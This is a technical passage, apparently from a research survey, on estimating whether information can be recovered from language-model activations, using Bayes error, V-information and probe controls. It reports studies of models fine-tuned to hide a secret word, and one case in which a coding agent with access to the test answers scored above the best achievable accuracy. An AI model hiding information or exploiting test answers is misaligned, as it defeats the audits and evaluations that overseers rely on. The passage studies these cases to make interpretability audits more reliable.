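In the first version of the persona example, H(Y|h) is 0.8 bits. The lowest error any decoder could reach is therefore between about 0.14, the smallest e that satisfies Fano's inequality, and 0.40, half of H(Y|h). In the second version, H(Y|h) is 1.36 bits, and the bounds are 0.30 and 0.68.

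| Method | What it needs | Recognizable blanks (true floor 0.30) | Activations that may point to the wrong persona (true floor 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1 − max p | True label probabilities | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbour | One label per activation, unlimited data | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.48 |
| Entropy bounds | H(Y\|h) | 0.14 to 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.68 |

These ranges assume that H(Y|h) is known exactly. Usually the only available figure is a trained decoder's cross-entropy loss on held-out examples, which on average is at least H(Y|h). Half the loss is therefore a valid upper bound on the floor. But substituting the loss for H(Y|h) in Fano's inequality doesn't give a valid lower bound. If a poorly trained decoder has a loss of 1.5 bits in the first version of the example, the inequality gives a "lower bound" of about 0.35, again above the true floor. A valid lower bound requires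 a figure known not to exceed H(Y|h), which a decoder's failure can't provide.

### How the estimators perform

Testing an estimator on real data is awkward because nobody knows the true Bayes error. The FeeBee framework gets around this by adding noise to the labels. If each label is replaced, with probability ρ, by one of the M labels at random, the Bayes error rises by a known rule:

new R* = R* + ρ(1 − 1/M − R*).

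In the persona example, randomizing half the labels raises the floor from 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.525. A good estimator's output should rise by the same amount.

Renggli and colleagues tested seven estimators on six datasets of images and reviews, using a score where 0 is a perfect estimator and 1 is random guessing. Nearest-neighbour methods gave the best lower bounds on every dataset, but no method was consistently best for upper bounds. The best lower-bound score was 0.02 on handwritten digits and 0.29 on SST2, a dataset of short film reviews. These scores use settings chosen for each dataset with FeeBee itself, so someone who has to choose settings without it should expect worse.

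FeeBee can miss an estimator whose estimates are much too high. For example, a classifier that ignores half the useful information might have an error rate of 0.45 where the true floor is 0.30. Randomizing half the labels in the test raises its error rate to 0.45 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.45) = 0.60, which is what the rule predicts for a task with a true floor of 0.45, so the noise doesn't reveal the overestimate. FeeBee catches it only by comparing the estimate with the error rate of the best known model, and Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that this model has to be strong. For a new type of activation decoder, the best known model may be the one being evaluated.

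Estimating the lowest possible error also requires many examples. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compared estimators on simulated data with two classes arranged in clusters and spheres. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall. To keep 95% of the estimates within a range of 5 percentage points, they needed at least 1,000 examples per class, and 2,500 with only four features. In one test with 20 features and 1,000 examples per class, the nearest-neighbour upper bound was as much as 10 points too high.

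An activation has thousands of features. Many of them vary together, so the data needed may grow more slowly than these simulations suggest, but a few thousand labelled activations are unlikely to be enough for a tight estimate. Reducing the activations to fewer dimensions helps nearest neighbours, and Renggli and colleagues found that every estimator needed some such transformation on real data. But a transformation can also discard information and raise the Bayes error. For example, keeping only the 50 directions in which the activations vary most may remove a weak signal of the persona, and the estimate then applies only to the reduced activations.

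The estimate also depends on the choice of distance. If one coordinate of the activation ranges over hundreds and the rest stay near 1, the straight-line distance depends almost entirely on that coordinate, whether or not it is relevant to the label. Dividing each coordinate by its typical size changes which activations are neighbours, but it leaves the Bayes error the same because the scaling is reversible. One can therefore try several distances and values of k (the number of neighbours that vote) and keep the lowest error rate, as long as a fresh set of examples confirms it. One can also include any ordinary classifier in the comparison. On one dataset, Renggli and colleagues got a much tighter upper bound from logistic regression, which is a linear probe, than from the nearest neighbour.

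### Resampling what the target model does next

When the label is the target model's own later behaviour, one can get real label probabilities by running the model again. For example, the label might be whether the model will refuse a request, and the activation might come from the last token of the request.

1. Keep the text up to that token, and have the target model continue it m times, with the same sampling settings that produced the training labels.
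2. Label each continuation in the same way as the training data.
3. Find the share of continuations with each label, and subtract the largest share from 1. If the model refuses in 70 of 100 continuations, the result is 0.30.
4. Repeat for many prefixes and average the results.

Resampling estimates the Bayes error given the text up to the token. No decoder that reads only the activation can do better, so this estimate is also a lower bound on the activation floor, and it doesn't depend on the quality of any decoder. The held-out error rate of the best decoder is an upper bound. If resampling gives 28% and a probe is wrong 31% of the time, the activation floor is between those two numbers, give or take sampling error, and a better decoder would improve little on the probe. If the probe is wrong 45% of the time, the floor could be anywhere from about 28% to 45%, and the cause of the errors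 is still unknown.

Sampling too few continuations makes the estimate too low. The most common label in a small sample is partly the most common by luck, so its share tends to overstate its true probability. With a single continuation, the share is always 100% and the estimate is always 0, however unpredictable the model is. Dai and colleagues consider two draws from a model that answers "yes" half the time. Half of such pairs agree, giving an estimate of 0, and half disagree, giving 0.5, so the average estimate is 0.25 when the true value is 0.5. The table shows the average estimate for three levels of unpredictability.

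| Continuations per prefix | "Yes" 50% of the time | "Yes" 70% of the time | "Yes" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

One way to fix this is to sample more continuations per prefix, especially where the labels are nearly tied. Adding more prefixes doesn't help, because the estimates for all of them are too low on average. Another option is to split each prefix's continuations in half, find the most common label in the first half, and measure how often that label is wrong in the second. On average this estimate is never too low, because picking the wrong label can only raise the error. Apart from random variation, the Bayes error therefore lies between the original estimate and the split one. The split estimate is a practical version of the correction by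 Ishida and colleagues, which requires knowing which label is truly more probable. The split version uses the first half to estimate this.

The sampling settings affect the floor because they partly determine how unpredictable the behaviour is. If the training labels come from a model that always picks its most likely token, the text up to the token determines the label, so the floor given that text is 0. The floor given the activation may still be high, because a single activation may not contain everything the model will use later. If another language model labels the continuations, any randomness in its judgments also raises the floor.

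The frequencies are also useful for evaluation. Dai and colleagues score each prediction by the true probability of the predicted label, rather than by whether it matches the outcome that occurred. By this measure, no decoder can do better than the Bayes error, even by luck. If a decoder's ordinary error rate is clearly below the Bayes error, the decoder must be getting information from somewhere else. In one of their tests, a coding agent with access to the test answers wrote a program that got 100% of them right, when the best possible accuracy from the input was 97.5%. For an activation oracle, the extra information might come from the wording of the question, or from test examples that also occur in the training data.

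Resampling doesn't help with labels about the source text, such as that the persona is a pirate or that the purge was in 1519. The text already contains this information, so the text floor is 0 and provides no useful lower bound. If a decoder succeeds, the activation holds the information, but a failure doesn't show that the information is missing, and with realistic amounts of data none of these estimators can reliably prove that it is.

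### Free-text answers

Bayes error assumes a fixed list of labels, but oracles and verbalizers produce sentences. If only the exact wording counts as correct, the floor is close to 1 for almost any description, because it can be phrased in so many ways. One can group answers with the same meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues do when they measure confidence, but the floor then depends on how coarse the groups are. If an activation encodes a purge at the Joseon court but leaves four years equally likely, the floor is 0.75 when the year has to be right and 0 when "a purge at the Joseon court" is enough. An estimate for free text is therefore meaningful only with the rule for deciding which answers match.

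Having many possible labels also weakens the entropy bounds. With 0.8 bits of remaining uncertainty, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the error rate of 0.14 for four labels but only about 0.05 for 1,000, because each error can account for more uncertainty when there are more possible labels.

Splitting a description into claims and treating each as a yes/no label is often easier. For the snippet about the purge, the labels could be whether the text is about Korea, whether it mentions a purge, and whether the year is 1519. Each label has its own floor, so a builder can find that the first two are recoverable even if the third remains in doubt. Claims that are rarely true need the balanced error, because answering "no" every time would almost always be right. Someone also has to choose the claims in advance, which gives up part of the reason for using a decoder that writes free text.

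## Measuring the information a limited decoder can use

When a label is about the source text, the activation should in theory contain it. The target model computes each activation from the text without randomness, and two different texts almost certainly give different activations. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore work out the text from the activation and read off the label. Yet trained decoders often fail to name a person or a year from a few sentences earlier. Shannon's measure of information can't explain this, because it doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. V-information counts only the information that a chosen family of decoders can use.

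### Different texts give different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that ordinary transformer language models are injective, meaning that, with probability one, any two different prompts have different activations at their last token. The proof assumes exact real-valued weights with random starting values, smooth components, a limit on prompt length and a finite number of gradient descent steps.

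Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are smooth (strictly, real-analytic), this distance is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them, like a curve on a plane. A single setting where the distance isn't zero rules out the first case, and they construct one in which an attention head copies the first differing token to the last position. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the thin set with probability one, and gradient descent can't move them onto it. The researchers also compared the activations of 100,000 real prompts in six language models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

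They conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". For someone training a decoder, this is too strong. The theorem covers only the text up to the token, so it doesn't help with a coin toss whose result the story hasn't reached. It also assumes unlimited precision, and real activations are rounded. In Llama-3.1-8B, an activation consists of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 65,536 bits. Each token is one of about 128,000 and so takes about 17 bits to specify. There are therefore more possible sequences of 3,900 tokens than possible activations, and some sequences must share one. (Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, so two sensible texts may never collide.)

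von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer and notes that clipping and low-precision training fall outside it. Activations are certain to remain distinct only if rounding moves each of them by less than half the smallest distance between any two. In experiments with up to 100,000 prompts, rounding Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations to 8 bits per number produced no collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs.

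The largest gap is the computation needed to recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues provide an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds each. But SIPIT needs the activations at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. With only the last activation, it would have to guess all the tokens at once, and the 20-token prompts in this test have about 10⁹⁴ possibilities. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

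In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) tried to train decoders to rebuild a 512-token input from only the last token's final-layer activation in a small language model. The decoders got about 5% of the tokens right, hardly better than the 4.7% they got with an untrained model. The same kind of decoder did much better when the activation was easier to decode, recovering 34% of the tokens with transformers trained specifically to store their input and 77% with another architecture. Badger accepts that every input in a dataset has its own activation, but calls a model invertible only if the inverse can be found with a realistic amount of computing, which Badger sets at about a day on one H100 chip.

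The blank activations in the four-persona example are therefore an idealization. In a real model, a pirate prompt and a butler prompt would leave slightly different activations at every later token, perhaps only in the last few digits. But if nobody could train a decoder to use this difference, the persona is effectively absent from the activations.

### Information relative to a family of decoders

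Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f in the family takes an input x, or a null input ∅ that says nothing, and outputs a probability for each label. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

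H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)].

("inf" is the smallest value, or the limit if no single predictor reaches it.) The V-information is the reduction in loss that the input makes possible:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The family V must satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If some member of V can output a distribution P, then V must also contain a member that outputs P whatever the input is, including ∅. Without this condition, receiving an input could make predictions worse, and the information could be negative. Linear probes meet the condition because their weights can be zero.

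If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Another special case is closely related to the score for NLAs. If the predictors output a normal distribution with a fixed spread, their loss is the squared error plus a constant, so the V-information is the fraction of variance explained times the total variance.

V-information doesn't obey the data processing inequality, because computation can make information easier to use. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no Shannon information, but a program that classifies ordinary text can use the decrypted version but not the encrypted one. Similarly, when an activation records the two witnesses' answers as +1 or −1, the V-information about whether they agree is 0 bits for linear probes, but it rises to 1 bit if a later layer multiplies the two numbers and stores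 the product. So a label may be easier to read from a later layer even though that layer can't contain more information about the text.

V-information can also be very different in the two directions. Modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but thought to be impossible to reverse in a reasonable time. A language model isn't designed to be such a function, but it resembles one in that computing a text's activation takes a single run of the model, while recovering the text from a single activation can be very hard. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding anything the observer can't distinguish from noise.

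In the four-persona example, the label has 2 bits of entropy and the activation supplies 1.2 of them, because it reveals the persona 60% of the time. Suppose that a linear probe can read the persona in only half of those cases, or 30% of all cases. In the other half, the activation encodes the persona in some nonlinear way, like the agreement of the witnesses, and gives a linear probe no hint. The best linear probe then has a loss of 0 in 30% of cases and 2 bits in the other 70%, so

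H_V(Y|X) = 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 bits, and I_V(X→Y) = 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 bits.

Of the original 2 bits, 0.8 are absent from the representation, 0.6 are present but inaccessible to linear probes, and 0.6 are usable by them. The lowest error rate for a linear probe is 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, compared with 0.30 for an unrestricted decoder. If a particular trained probe has a loss of 1.5 bits on new examples, it fails to extract 0.1 of the 0.6 usable bits.

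### Estimating it

To estimate V-information, one trains two decoders and compares their losses, as Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, describe:

1. Choose V to match the decoder that will eventually be trained. For an activation oracle, this means the same starting model, the same layer and the same way of inserting activations.
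2. Train one decoder on the activations and their labels.
3. Train another on the same labels with a null input.
4. Measure both average losses on held-out examples, and subtract the first from the second.

For a fixed list of labels, the null decoder only has to learn how common each label is. An oracle's null decoder should still receive the question, since otherwise the activation gets credit for whatever the question gives away. (The formula that Karvonen and colleagues use to insert activations divides by the activation's length, so a vector of zeros won't work as the null input. It is simpler to leave the placeholder token unchanged.)

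The two decoders need to be trained equally well. Undertraining the decoder that sees the activations makes the estimate too low, while undertraining the null decoder makes it too high. Overfitting also lowers the estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the data, the V-information estimates were at their lowest, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had begun assigning lower probability to the right answers well before they started giving wrong ones.

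Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a slightly different estimate, which uses the lowest losses that the family can reach on the N available examples. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate is within

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true V-information, in natural units. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise on N examples. For simple families it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the estimate converges even when the activations have thousands of dimensions. Shannon information has no comparable guarantee in high dimensions.

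The bound is loose. With B = 5, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 0.4 bits, too much to distinguish 0.6 usable bits from 0.3. For a large decoder that can memorize random labels, R makes the bound useless. Measuring the losses on held-out examples is much more precise. In the linear persona example, 10,000 held-out examples give a standard error of about 0.01 bits. This standard error covers only the random variation in the test set, not the possibility that training missed the best decoder in the family.

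That possibility is more serious for some families than for others. Training a linear probe with cross-entropy has no false minima, so with enough data, a low estimate is good evidence that linear probes can't access the information. By contrast, no estimate of the Bayes error can reliably show that information is absent. Fine-tuning a language model has no such guarantee, so a low estimate may mean that no model in the family can use the information, or only that training didn't reach one that can. For choosing training targets, the difference may not matter much if the final decoder will be trained the same way.

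### Scores for single examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a score for each example, the pointwise V-information (PVI):

PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y),

where g is the null decoder and g′ the decoder that receives the input. The score is the number of bits by which the input reduces the loss on the correct label, and its average over the data is the V-information. In the linear persona example, PVI is log₂ 4 + log₂ 1 = 2 bits when the probe can read the persona, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 bits, as before.

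A negative score means the decoder would have done better without the input. One cause is a wrong label. Ethayarajh and colleagues found mislabelled sentences among the lowest scores in a dataset of grammar judgments. In all three datasets they examined, predictions tended to become correct once the score rose above about 0.5 bits. Scores from different language models were strongly correlated on one dataset (above 0.80), but only moderately on the grammar judgments (0.40 to 0.65).

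These scores could help filter training data, but each one partly reflects chance. In the version of the persona example where every activation points to a persona and that persona is correct 70% of the time, the best decoder's score is 2 + log₂ 0.7 = 1.49 bits when the persona is correct and 2 + log₂ 0.1 = −1.32 bits when it is wrong. Identical activations with different labels can have very different scores, so a single negative score doesn't show that this kind of target is unrecoverable.

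Averaging the scores over a group, such as all questions about personas, removes most of the chance variation. But as Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, the average isn't the V-information of that group, because the decoders were trained on the whole dataset. A decoder trained only on persona questions might do better.

When labels are whole texts, *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) averages the log-probabilities over all the tokens in the label. This keeps long labels from dominating, but it can hide the one detail that matters, such as the year in the purge description, so it is better to score such details separately. The paper counts anything below 0.01 bits as zero, because estimates from finite data can fall slightly above or below zero.

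### Subtracting what a baseline already provides

A decoder may predict a label without using anything interesting in the activation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on sentence pairs, the full pairs provided 0.969 bits about whether one sentence followed from the other. The words the two sentences shared provided 0.289 bits on their own, although shared words don't determine whether one sentence follows from the other. Similarly, an oracle might get its answer from the question it is asked, or from a word next to the activation.

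Subtracting the baseline's V-information from the activation's does not correct for this if the two provide different parts of the answer. Suppose the question's wording narrows the persona to pirate or butler in half the cases, and to poet or robot in the other half. The activation shows only whether the persona is flamboyant (pirate or poet) or reserved (butler or robot). Each provides 1 bit, so the subtraction gives 0 and the activation looks useless, even though the two together always identify the persona.

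Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the baseline B to both decoders:

I_V(X→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X).

One probe receives the baseline and the activation side by side, and the other receives the baseline and a row of zeros. In the persona example, the activation reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, so it adds 1 bit of information.

They applied this to parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings. With the embeddings as the baseline, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20, so the second layer had lost less information than subtraction suggested. In RoBERTa, a larger model, part-of-speech information that wasn't in the embeddings also remained usable in much deeper layers than subtraction suggested.

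The right baseline for an activation decoder depends on the purpose. Using the question as the baseline shows what the activation contributes to an oracle's answers. Adding the nearby text to the baseline gives a stricter measure, because it excludes what the decoder gains from text inversion. An activation might carry plenty of V-information about a pirate persona label given the question alone, but almost none once both decoders can also read "It be blue, matey!"

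### Strong probes or simple ones

Before V-information became widely known, researchers disagreed about what probes measure. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the activations represent. They noted that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from an activation that preserves all of its input.

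Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to test how well a probe can memorize labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained probes to predict these labels from ELMo's activations. A probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and the control task its selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. They therefore prefer probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control.

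Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue instead for using the best available probe, however complex, when the aim is to measure how much information an activation contains about a label. Any probe's average loss can only overestimate the uncertainty that remains about the label once the activation is known, so the best probe gives the closest estimate. They also object that selectivity penalizes memorization, which is part of knowing a language. The ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table that gives the most common label for any word it hasn't seen.

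But Pimentel and colleagues' argument also undermines their own measure. They assume that, ignoring rounding, every word in every sentence has a unique activation. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar result for transformers that read from left to right. If the assumption holds, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would teach us only about the language, not the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction may be the useful quantity, and call for a rigorous definition of it.

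Their experiments show why such a measure is needed. They compared BERT, a language model whose activations depend on context, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector everywhere. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as fastText's vectors, because they also identify the word. But for parts of speech in Turkish, the strongest probes they could train extracted 0.13 bits less from BERT than from fastText. They found a gain from BERT over fastText in only five of eleven languages.

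Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one measure of ease. Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In the "online" version, Alice sends a small first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, so that a label with predicted probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They repeat this with larger and larger blocks. With K possible labels and n examples, the total length is

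L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the probe learns the pattern from a few examples, the later blocks are cheap. If it has to memorize labels one by one, it keeps paying for them. Another version of the method charges for the probe's weights directly.

Voita and Titov repeated the control task on ELMo with a neural network probe. Sending the labels without any learning would take about 5,100 kilobits.

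| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Online length, real labels | Online length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, yet those labels take almost twice as many bits to send. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. The two versions of the method agreed closely here, but earlier work on images had found the version that also encodes the probe's weights much looser. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats that warning, so the online version is safer. It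 is also easier to add to an existing probe.

Control tasks need more care when the decoder is a language model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompted language model used as a probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Selectivity, the gap between these two scores, would rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested otherwise. The random labels depend on the word's identity, which the activations encode, so success on the control task isn't due to the probe alone.

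A control can instead target a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might learn only to recognize position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position. For an oracle, one could similarly shuffle answers among examples with the same question.

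Hewitt and colleagues, two of whom had proposed control tasks, responded to Pimentel and colleagues in 2021. They accept the theorem but deny that probes should estimate mutual information. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. If linear probes can extract the property, the model has already done most of the computation needed to make it available.

Pimentel and colleagues are right that information is present if any decoder can recover it, and that a weak decoder's failure is only weak evidence that it is absent. This matters most when missing something would be dangerous, such as when checking whether activations leak a user's private data. A simple family of decoders is better for finding out what the target model has computed, because a powerful decoder may compute things that the target model never did.

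When V-information is used to decide whether a training target is recoverable, V should be the family that the finished decoder will come from, not the family of the strongest or simplest probes. If a linear probe can extract 0.6 bits about the persona and an oracle can extract 1.1, the target is reasonable for the oracle, but nearly half of its information would be noise for the probe. Description length also reflects how many examples the decoder will need, which V-information does not measure. Two targets may both have 1.1 usable bits, but if the oracle needs a thousand examples to learn one and a million to learn the other, training on 50,000 examples will teach it to read the first but guess at the second.

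## Finding out why a decoder misses: absent, inaccessible or not reported

When a decoder gives a wrong answer, a few quick tests can help show whether the information it needed was absent, inaccessible or not reported. The activations are a sensible place to start, because no change to a decoder can recover an answer that is missing from its input. The next step is to examine where the decoder's answers come from.

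### A fresh probe on the same activation

Suppose an oracle names the right persona only 40% of the time. A researcher can save a few thousand of the activations the oracle received, train a new linear probe to distinguish the four personas, and test it on new conversations. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the activations held most of the missing information in a simple form, and the oracle failed to report it.

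But a probe may succeed through a shortcut. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks how information becomes readable in language models during pretraining. On three sets of questions about numbers, probes scored 0.86 to 0.89 (0.5 is chance) before the model had learned anything. The test questions used new pairs of numbers, but each number also appeared in the probe's training questions, so the probe could probably learn a value for each number from its token. High scores after pretraining therefore don't show that the model compares the numbers. The shortcut matters less when diagnosing a decoder, because the decoder could have used it too.

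A successful probe also doesn't show that the target model uses the information. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tests whether models can identify who performs an action in sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave." In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe scored 1.000, but the model's own answers scored only 0.792, as did reading the activations through its output layer. An oracle could report this information perfectly and still be a poor guide to the model's answers.

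A failed probe proves much less than a successful one. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the information may be in a form that a linear probe can't recover well, as with the agreement of the two witnesses.

The obvious next step is a nonlinear probe, but it can fail for lack of data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes for detecting bias in language model activations. Linear probes made 69 of 72 possible detections, while two kinds of nonlinear probe made 46 and 53 from the same number of examples. Nonlinear probes can therefore miss information that a linear probe can read. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) repeats the opposite concern, that a powerful probe may do the computation itself. This matters little when the question is only whether a decoder could have found the answer.

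*Representation in large language models* (2025) counts the failure of every probe as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing. How strong it is depends on the probes. A useful check is to train the same probes, on the same number of examples, to predict something the activation certainly contains, such as the general topic. If they fail at that too, the problem is in the set-up. Even if they succeed, the original failure is evidence only about the activations tested, and the information may be at another layer or token.

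### Other layers and positions

The next step is to repeat the probe at several layers and tokens. Repeating only the decoder can mislead, because it may do badly at layers it wasn't trained on. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model, and found much worse results at 0% and 10%. They suggest this is because early layers contain less of the relevant information and because the oracles had never trained on them. Training a separate probe at each layer avoids the second problem. The oracles also did worse on secret-keeping tests at 75% depth than at 50%, which an unfamiliar layer can't explain because they had trained on both depths.

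In an even clearer case, Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA only on activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. For six models that were hiding a secret word, the NLA named the word more reliably from an earlier layer's activations. Since it had not been trained on that layer, the word must have been easier to read there.

The choice of layer often makes little difference. Bauer and colleagues got their best single-layer results 62% of the way through the target model, but their overall benchmark score there was only 0.025 higher than at the halfway point, on a scale where 0 is chance.

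The choice of token positions can matter more. The original oracle's explanations of why the target model was about to change course in its reasoning scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Testing the last token alone would have understated the available information.

The best number of positions to average over depends on how the information is spread across them. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions of activations from the start of the target model's reply mentioned the secret word far more often than descriptions from anywhere else, so averaging over more tokens diluted the signal. But when the target model had made up a fact, activations throughout the made-up passage were about equally informative, and averaging helped until the window extended beyond the passage.

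If the probe succeeds at another layer or position, the decoder needs a different input. If it fails everywhere, the label is more likely to be unrecoverable. However, giving the decoder more positions also lets it reconstruct more of the text, so an improvement could come from text inversion.

### No activation, and an activation from another text

A decoder's answers may not depend on the activation. To test this, one can ask the same questions with no activation, and again with activations from unrelated texts. If the score hardly changes, the decoder is answering from the question, from common answers in its training data, or from facts stored in its weights. Both tests are worth running because a decoder that was never trained on empty inputs may respond oddly to one, whereas an activation from another text is a normal input.

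This control can expose false successes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses an NLA to find the word a fine-tuned model is hiding, and counts a success if any of four descriptions mentions it. For models hiding other words, the descriptions mentioned "book" 40% of the time, so successes on the model hiding "book" are weak evidence that the NLA decoded anything from the activation differences.

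When a control swaps in activations from another text, that text has to be unrelated to the original. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) first swapped each activation with the next one in the dataset, and the control scored 0.163, well above chance. Neighbouring entries often came from the same document and contained the same facts. Shifting the activations by half the dataset's length lowered the score to chance.

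Chance itself may not be 50% in such tests. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a language model to pick the true account of a conversation from a list in which up to eight others had one or two details changed. Even with the wrong conversation as evidence, it ranked the true account above a false one 60% of the time, because the false accounts had features in common that gave them away. Denamganaï therefore measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right evidence covers:

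gain = (score − score with the wrong evidence) / (1 − score with the wrong evidence).

If the wrong evidence gives 0.56 and the right evidence 0.615, the gain is only about 12%.

The decoder's own knowledge is the hardest of these sources to rule out, because it usually overlaps with the target model's. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues avoided this overlap by teaching a target model about invented people about whom the decoder had no information. Their decoder was trained on LatentQA, and they tested it on six attributes of these people, such as country and favourite food.

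When the attributes matched what the people's names suggested, the decoder named the right country 72% of the time. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people before teaching them to the target model, the decoder's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target model had learned. With invented names and invented attributes, it got nothing right.

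Next they taught the decoder about the invented people too. Averaged over the six attributes, it was right 24% of the time when the target model had also learned about them. When they used a target model that had never heard of these people, it was right 27% of the time. The activations can't have contained facts the target model never learned, so those correct answers came from the decoder. (Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of them may have been lucky guesses.)

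These results show that a decoder can give correct answers without reading them from the target model, but not why it failed to read facts the target model knew. A linear probe for the same attributes averaged only 25%, so those facts may not have been accessible in the activations.

### A text-only model given the same tokens

The next comparison is with a language model that receives the text instead of the activations. If this model answers as well as the decoder, the decoder's correct answers don't show that it extracted any information beyond what is in the text.

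Li and colleagues ran this comparison on six sets of questions that earlier work had used to evaluate decoders, such as which currency a country uses. For Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA decoder and the plain model given the text both averaged 64%. For Ministral 8B, the decoder averaged 61% and the plain model given the text averaged 68%. The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then answered the questions from its reconstructions. This matched the decoder on most of the question sets, so reconstructing the text could account for much of the decoder's success.

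Which text-only model to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests on facts about authors, Qwen3-8B did better with NLA descriptions than with the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still with the text alone. The comparison with Qwen shows that the descriptions bring out something Qwen can't report itself, while the one with Opus shows that an auditor who had the text wouldn't have needed them.

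One can also keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran identical text through three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hide a different word, and the same NLA gave a different answer for each copy. Text inversion can't explain the difference, because the text was the same. The test of whether an oracle could detect missing information in a problem also used identical fragments of text, but the oracle failed.

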